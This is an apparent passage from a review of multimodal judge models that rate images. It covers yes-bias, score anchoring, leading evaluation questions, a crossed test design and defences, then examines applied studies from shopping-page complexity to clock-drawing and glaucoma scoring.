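| NaturalBench | 50.0% | 85.7% | 60.2% | 21.6% |
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% | 79.0% | 30.8% |

The Winoground figures also show that this model's yes answers are unreliable. Out of 1,000 prompts, it answered yes to about 954 and no to 46. To reach 53.4% accuracy, it must have been right in about 494 of the yes answers and 40 of the no answers. Its yes answers were therefore correct 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and its no answers were correct 87% of the time.

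The bias was strongest where the model had to notice small differences. It did not appear in MME, where many questions are about a whole scene, a landmark or a film. In another test, the model had to say whether an object was present, and the correct answer was yes half the time. It answered yes 49.7% of the time when the absent objects were random and 57.9% when they were things that would fit the scene. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model answers yes by default when it has only a coarse impression of the picture.

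If that is right, yes-bias gets worse as a staged conversation moves from simple to complex questions. LLaVA-1.5 would probably answer "Is there a cat?" correctly, but if the cat is next to a car, it might wrongly agree that the cat is on the hood. Open questions such as "Where is the cat?" avoid the problem because they can't be answered with yes.

Newer models may have the opposite bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning favoured the word "no", scoring −0.70 on a scale from −1 (always no) to 1 (always yes). It also tended to choose whichever option came last. Although the trials used only text, the result is a good reason to measure a judge model's bias before correcting for it.

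### When one score pulls on the next

The clearest measurements of anchoring between scores come from studies of text evaluation. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency were almost perfectly correlated (0.979), compared with a correlation of 0.315 for human experts.

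A general impression of each summary could produce the same pattern even if GPT-4 never looked back at its earlier score. Changing the order of the ratings is a better test. When GPT-3.5 rated coherence first, its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.400 with the experts' scores. This fell to 0.391 when coherence came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. The drop is large enough to matter but much smaller than the correlation of 0.979 might suggest.

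In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5, either with no history or with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its previous score. They made up that score by picking a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

| Judge model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
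| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 |

The fall is statistically clear for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The planted score may not have caused all of the fall, because the note also mentioned a revision and an earlier attempt. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's scores fell by about the same amount whether the planted score was 1.0 or 3.9. All the planted scores were low, so the experiment does not show whether a high one would raise ratings.

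A wrong earlier label had a similar effect on verdicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. For 219 of them, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without one. An older model had misclassified the other 222 messages. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of these correctly without the older model's label in the prompt, and 11.3% with it. If the same happened in a staged rating, the model would find it harder to correct an early mistake, such as reporting a black cat.

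This still differs from a staged rating, where the earlier score is the model's own and concerns a different aspect. Xiong and colleagues had their multimodal judges compare written answers about images on one criterion at a time, so their results cannot show how strongly a judgement on one criterion would influence the next.

An evaluator could measure anchoring in a staged image rating by changing the realism score that appears earlier in the conversation. The model would rate the same pictures for caption match twice, once after a planted realism score of 3 and once after a planted 9. If the match scores averaged 5.0 and 6.2 (invented numbers), each extra point of realism would raise the match score by (6.2 − 5.0) / (9 − 3), or 0.2 points. This effect should be zero, because a picture's realism has nothing to do with whether it matches its caption. The test would be less informative for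 an overall score, which should depend partly on realism.

### Questions fitted to the human labels

The evaluator can also steer the answer. In the crudest version, they read the human ratings and then write questions for each picture that point to whatever people noticed. If the model gives a low score when asked "Isn't the cat on the ground?", its score matches the human ratings because the question contained people's objection.

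Choosing among sets of questions can inflate agreement more subtly, even if none of the questions is leading. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 sets on the same 150 rated pictures and reports the best one. If every set has a true correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, each measured correlation has a standard error of about (1 − 0.5²) / √149 = 0.06. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 results would on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the truth, or 0.61. In practice, the errors are correlated because every set is tested on the same pictures. If that correlation is 0.75, the inflation halves and the best set appears to reach about 0.56. This gain of 0.06 comes from luck alone and is three times what Tu and colleagues found for answering the questions before scoring.

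Human labels can be used to improve the questions, as long as the result is tested on different labels. Stureborg and colleagues, for example, developed their prompts on one collection of rated summaries and tested them on another.

### When guidance is legitimate

A fair objection to all this is that human raters receive guidance too. Xiong and colleagues gave their nine annotators detailed guidelines, had them judge one criterion at a time, and had them discuss 20 practice examples as a group until they reached a consensus. The annotators agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.72 on open-ended tasks and 0.81 on reasoning tasks. People would not normally call these ratings rigged because of the guidelines, so it would be odd to deny a judge model the same help.

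This objection is right as long as people and models get the same guidance and the answer still depends on the picture. "Check where the cat is in relation to the car" meets the second condition, but "Notice that the cat is not on the hood" doesn't, because it gives the answer. If the questions are leading, people and models could agree on an answer that neither took from the picture, even when both get the same questions.

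### A crossed test

Whether the picture still decides the answer is something an evaluator can test. The test needs two pictures for every caption, one that matches and one with a small mistake, such as a grey cat beside the car. An unrelated picture would be too easy, because even a biased judge usually notices one. The judge model then rates every picture with neutral questions and with leading ones:

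- **Neutral:** "What colour is the cat? Where is it?"
- **Approving:** "Can you see the black cat standing on the hood?"
- **Critical:** "What is wrong with the cat's colour and position?"

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column gives the share of the 100 captions for which the matching picture scored higher, and the other columns give average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Version | Matching pictures | Mismatching pictures | Average | Gap | Matching picture higher |
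|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 78% |
| Neutral stages | 8.1 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 93% |
| Approving stages | 8.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 73% |
| Critical stages | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 86% |

Steering shows in the average score, which is 8.1 with approving questions and 5.0 with critical ones, although the pictures are the same in every row. Whether the questions help shows in the gap between the scores for matching and mismatching pictures. Neutral stages nearly double this gap compared with the single prompt, because the model marks down the mismatching pictures and gives the matching ones almost the same scores. If the neutral stages had instead produced scores of 9.0 and 7.0, the gap would still be 2.0, and the questions would only have made the model more generous.

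The last column shows whether a wider gap means the model is better at telling the pictures apart. A model can widen the gap just by using more of the scale, but that will not make it put the matching picture first more often. The version in the critical row gives scores that are too low overall but orders the pictures better than the single prompt does, so a version can be both biased and useful.

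An ordinary agreement test can miss steering when most of the pictures are good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge gives each picture a pass or fail. With neutral questions, it passes 85% of matching pictures and 10% of mismatching ones. With approving questions, it passes 98% of the matching pictures and 80% of the mismatching ones.

| Share of pictures that match | Right verdicts, neutral questions | Right verdicts, approving questions |
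|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 94% |
| 50% | 88% | 59% |

The approving questions look clearly better on the first set, although they let through four out of five bad pictures. This problem grows as image generators improve and fewer of their pictures have obvious mistakes.

Testing 200 pictures is affordable because it takes 3,200 requests: 200 for the single prompt and 3,000 for the three staged versions, which have five prompts each. If people also rate the pictures with each set of questions, the evaluator can see whether leading questions change people's ratings as much as the model's.

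### Defences and what they cost

**Answering without the caption.** The model describes the picture and answers the questions before it sees the caption. This is the most direct defence against caption leakage, and it requires only an extra request. The early questions should be open, since yes/no questions repeat words from the caption. Lai and Huang's results also show that hiding text can lower accuracy for some models, so an evaluator should first compare both versions on a small set of rated pictures.

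**Paired positive and negative wordings.** The evaluator asks both "Is the cat on the hood?" and "Is the cat on the ground?" and counts the answers only if they are consistent. A model that answers yes to both shows a bias toward yes. Pairing doubles the number of yes/no questions. Balancing the right answers across the whole set requires fewer questions, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Q-BENCH+*, a test of how well models perceive image quality. After noticing that some models tended to answer yes, they made "no" the right answer to about 40% of the yes/no questions.

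Paired wordings can still miss a bias. In Huang's experiment, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost neutral when the yes/no questions were reversed (−0.08), but when the answers were labelled A and B, it had a pull of 0.42 toward whichever one affirmed the question. In the yes/no version, a preference for affirming and a preference for the word "no" had presumably cancelled out. Paired wordings also can't catch a model that consistently answers as if the cat is on the hood, so the crossed test needs mismatching pictures.

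Getting each score in a **separate session** prevents one score from anchoring another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses this as its main method for text. However, the model has to process the picture again each time and loses its earlier answers. A sensible compromise is to keep factual answers such as "grey" in the conversation and delete the scores.

Telling the model to ignore earlier scores is a less reliable substitute. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on one summary, the planted score lowered the rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. The warning did work on the marketing messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

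**Reversed order.** Running the stages in two orders and averaging the results reduces the influence of whichever score comes first, though the overall score still has to come last. This takes twice as many runs, and it cancels the effect fully only if the influence is equally strong in both directions. That is doubtful, because question-order effects in surveys of people are uneven. Even if the effect doesn't fully cancel, the difference between the two orders shows how much the order matters.

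**Fixing the questions before anyone sees the human labels** prevents both leading questions and questions that match the labels by chance, and it costs nothing to run. But once the evaluator has seen where the model and people disagree, they can't repair a bad question without new labels for the next test. Splitting the labels in advance solves most of this problem. With 300 rated pictures, an evaluator could use 100 to improve the questions and keep 200 for the final test. For a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise only from 0.043 to 0.053.

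## Reports from applied image rating

Some researchers have used judge models for practical tasks, such as finding cluttered shopping pages, houses that need repairs, or drawings that suggest cognitive impairment. Unlike most tests on generated pictures, these studies have real tasks and often expert raters. Their weak point is usually the comparison, because someone who needs a working tool has little reason to also test a version that differs in only one respect.

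### Twenty-five questions about a shopping page

In *Exploring Diagnostic Prompting Approach for Multimodal LLM-based Visual Complexity Assessment*, Murtadak, Kim and Akula (2025) of Amazon had Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge whether 200 pages of Amazon search results looked complex. Four to seven volunteers with expertise in search had labelled each page, and by consensus they called 59 pages complex and 141 not complex.

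The standard prompt had Claude score each page on six principles from Gestalt psychology (a theory of how people group what they see), then give an overall complexity score from 1 to 5. The diagnostic prompt contained 25 questions, such as whether products looked too similar or had too many badges, followed by a request for a complexity rating.

The paper says the standard prompt asks about complexity directly, but that prompt also splits the judgement into parts. The experiment therefore compares six abstract parts with 25 concrete questions. It also doesn't test a staged conversation, because Claude received all 25 questions in one request.

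The standard prompt may also have been confusing. On its scale for simplicity, 1 means highly complex and 5 highly simple, but the instructions for the final "visual complexity score" don't specify which end means complex. The prompt included a worked example, which may have made this clear.

### A large gain or a small loss

The paper's main result is that F1, which measures how well a judge finds the complex pages, rose by 858%, from 0.031 to 0.297. The paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts show more than F1 alone. The last two columns show the scores a judge would get by giving every page the same answer.

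| | Standard prompt | 25 questions | Always "not complex" | Always "complex" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex pages found (of 59) | 1 | 15 | 0 | 59 |
| False alarms (of 141) | 4 | 26 | 0 | 141 |
| Correct verdicts (of 200) | 138 | 130 | 141 | 59 |
| F1 | 0.031 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.456 |
| Kappa | −0.016 | 0.077 | 0 | 0 |

The F1 and kappa figures here come from the counts. For the 25 questions, the paper gives slightly lower values, 0.297 and 0.071. The formula for F1 is:

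F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed)

F1 is 2 / (2 + 4 + 58), or 0.031, for the standard prompt and 30 / (30 + 26 + 44), or 0.300, for the 25 questions. F1 ignores the pages that the judge correctly calls not complex, and it started near zero, so finding 14 more complex pages produced a very large percentage gain. The number of correct verdicts counts all pages equally, and it fell by eight because the 14 extra finds came with 22 extra false alarms.

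Both descriptions are accurate. The diagnostic prompt is the better choice if missing a complex page is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm (22 / 14).

However, there is little evidence that the questions made Claude better at telling complex pages from the others. It flagged 25% of the complex pages and 18% of the others, a gap of about one standard error. Flagging 41 pages at random would find 12 complex ones on average, only three fewer than Claude found, and give an F1 of about 0.24. Most of the rise in F1 therefore comes from flagging more pages.

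The paper also reports a significance test with a p-value of 0.29. This value fits a comparison of correct verdicts in which the new prompt corrected 18 pages and introduced errors on 26 others. If so, the net loss of eight pages could easily be due to chance, and the test does not assess the rise in F1.

The questions may have steered Claude towards "complex". All 25 ask about a fault, so every "yes" counts against the page. Lowering the cutoff on the standard prompt's five-point score might have had the same effect, and the paper doesn't say which scores counted as complex. A fairer comparison would set the cutoffs so that both prompts flagged the same number of pages, then count how many of those were complex.

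### Where the questions came from

Murtadak and colleagues wrote the questions from the reasons people had given for calling pages complex. In the main text they report using a sample of the annotations, but in the appendix they report collecting reasons across the 200 pages. They describe no separate test pages, so they probably fitted the questions to the same labels they tested them against. Agreement was very low even with this advantage, and it could be lower on new pages.

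The researchers also fitted a decision tree to Claude's answers to see which questions best predicted its verdicts. The question about too many badges had the most importance (38.6%), although badges came eighth among people's reasons, according to the appendix. The question about loud colours and highlights was second (22.1%). People's most common complaint, that products looked too similar, had an importance of only 5.5%, and their second most common, small or excessive text, had 10.7%.

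This suggests that Claude and people relied on different features, but the two measures aren't equivalent. If Claude had said that products looked too similar on nearly every page, that answer would have had almost no importance in the tree, because it couldn't distinguish the pages. The failures are more direct evidence. Everyone who labelled the results for "Magic Eraser" called them complex, citing similar products and dense text, but Claude said they weren't complex, even with the 25 questions.

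### Building condition with and without the parts

*Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models' ratings with human ratings. Seven people rated the condition of buildings in 1,281 street photos from 1 (uninhabitable) to 5 (excellent). The models received written criteria for each rating and had to assess paint, windows, structure and maintenance before giving an overall rating.

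The best untrained model, LLaMA 4 Scout, had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the average human rating. The human raters also averaged 0.78 when the researchers compared each one with the average of the others. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that assessing the four parts helped.

The researchers tested a version without the parts on Gemma 3 27B, which did almost as well as LLaMA 4 Scout. To get faster replies, they asked the model for only the overall rating, either as a number or as a word such as "good".

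| What Gemma wrote | Spearman | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| The four parts, then a number | 0.77 | 3.29 |
| The four parts, then a word | 0.77 | 3.00 |
| A number only | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| A word only | 0.78 | 0.08 |

Writing about the parts raised agreement by 0.07 when the final rating was a number, well beyond chance with this many photos. It made no real difference when the rating was a word. An evaluator who tested only numbers would have concluded that writing about the parts helps, without learning that switching from a number to a word works just as well and is about 40 times faster.

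Yao and colleagues suggest that a number on its own has less meaning than a word, so it is harder for the model to link to a particular condition. Writing about the parts first may supply the missing meaning. This could also explain some of the gains in other experiments. In 2024, for instance, GPT-4V benefited from describing a picture's quality, compared with a plain prompt that allowed only a score.

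Training on human labels helped more than the parts did. After training on 500 labelled photos, Gemma reached 0.82 on 481 separate photos using only a word, compared with 0.78 before training. The best individual human rater had reached 0.81 on the full set.

### Twelve questions in shuffled order

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 attributes of a house and its surroundings, such as safety and energy efficiency. Each model answered all 12 questions in one request and did this five times for each of 143 photos, with the questions in a different order each time. Few studies of image rating have varied question order.

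Any two runs gave the same answer in 86% of cases for GPT-5.4, 90% for Gemini and 94% for Claude. The study had no runs with a fixed order, so it can't separate the effect of order from random variation. Still, the two together changed few answers, which is reassuring for checklists. However, the questions were about separate attributes and did not lead up to an overall score.

Six architecture experts answered the same questions for 25 of the photos. Their answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, compared with 0.92 for the three models together. Claude was the most consistent model, but Gemini's answers correlated more strongly with the experts' (Pearson's r of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for Claude).

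### Scores for clock drawings

Doctors sometimes ask a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven, because mistakes can be a sign of cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several models score 597 of these drawings from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Human raters had given each score to about 100 of the drawings.

GPT-5 did best of the multimodal models. It was off by 0.67 points on average and came within one point of the human score for 92% of drawings. These figures don't show how strongly its scores leaned towards the middle of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5.

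The researchers tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt. One added 30 scored drawings as examples, five for each score. The other removed the clinical wording and told the model it was an expert in image quality instead of neuropsychology.

| Prompt | Average error | True 0s scored correctly | True 5s scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
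| Without clinical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped most at the top of the scale, but GPT-5 still scored about half of the best drawings too low and 59% of the worst too high. Keeping the score definitions but removing the clinical wording around the scale cut accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

Some bias towards the middle of the scale is unavoidable, because when the true score is 0, a wrong score can only be too high. An image model that the researchers trained on human scores also erred in this direction, on 25.6% of drawings compared with 34.0% for GPT-5.

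Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can perceive the differences but avoids extreme scores. In their data, however, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, so it does use the top score. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one. It seems more likely that the model cannot tell a 4 from a 5, at least by the human raters' standard.

If that is right, it might help to ask about details, such as whether all twelve numbers are present and where each hand points. The study didn't test this, since every prompt told the model to return only a score. Its results show how much examples and wording matter, but not whether staged questions would reduce the remaining bias.

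The study also shows that an applied test should count both missed cases and false alarms, because, as with the Amazon pages, finding more cases is not enough to show that a judge is better. With scores of 3 or lower treated as a sign of impairment, GPT-5 caught 88% of the drawings in that range and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. The newer GPT-5.4 caught 97% but wrongly flagged 55%.

### What a closer comparison can show

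*Vision-Capable LLMs in Microsurgery* compares two models with expert surgeons on photos of 200 stitched arteries from chicken legs. ChatGPT 5.2 matched the experts exactly on 65.9% of items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 53.9%. Both models used the same prompt and scoring guide, so the results show which model did better at this task but don't measure the guide's effect. Expert raters make an applied result more relevant, but they can't replace a matched control, which keeps the model, images, criteria and answer scale the same and removes only the staged questions.

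The strongest applied result in favour of splitting a rating into several questions comes from Wang, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?*. They had models rate wheelchair access at 407 places on a university campus from street photos, and compared the ratings with how long a wheelchair stayed in each place, so a more negative correlation is better. Asking ten questions instead of one changed the correlation from −0.213 to −0.540 for InternVL3-78B and from −0.268 to −0.470 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

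Both changes are far beyond chance, but they may not come from the questions alone. The ten-question versions also received accessibility guidance from experts and official standards, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the single-question versions did. Without that guidance, the correlation in a separate test was −0.40 for both models. The measure used for comparison is also indirect. A researcher pushed an able-bodied person in the wheelchair, and a long stop could have been due to a traffic light. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the questions brought the ratings closer to people's judgements.

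In *UrbanAlign*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare pairs of street photos on qualities such as safety and beauty, and checked its choices against human judgements. It agreed with people in 56.7% of cases when it chose directly and 55.4% when it scored several aspects of each photo. A staged version, in which it described the photos, argued for high and low scores, and then decided, reached 55.9%. The direct prompt had a small advantage because it didn't allow ties, which the researchers counted as errors.

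A statistical model that adjusted the staged scores to fit human ratings of other photos raised accuracy to 72.2%. Similar adjustment brought the unstaged aspect scores to only 51.9%, so the stages may have produced more useful information than the raw verdicts suggest. But the researchers tuned the adjustment to get the 72.2%, and it isn't clear that they tuned it equally for the unstaged scores. The experiment does show that the stages gave no benefit without human ratings to calibrate the scores.

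In *Evaluating multimodal large language models for differential diagnosis of high myopia*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four models eye scans and test reports from 100 very short-sighted patients, half of whom had glaucoma. They used the same prompt with each model's reasoning switched off and on. This is one of the cleanest matched controls in these reports, although it tests free reasoning rather than staged questions.

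| Model | Glaucoma found (of 50), off → on | False alarms (of 50), off → on | Correct (of 100), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 16 → 35 | 17 → 10 | 49 → 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 → 23 | 0 → 0 | 65 → 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 → 45 | 10 → 17 | 83 → 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45 → 45 | 20 → 26 | 75 → 69 |

Only Qwen's change in accuracy was statistically significant. With reasoning on, it found more than twice as many cases and raised fewer false alarms, so it got better at telling the two groups apart. Gemini found two more cases but also raised seven more false alarms, which is closer to what happened with the Amazon pages. A study of Qwen alone would have made reasoning look essential for this task, but Gemini with reasoning off had the highest accuracy of all.
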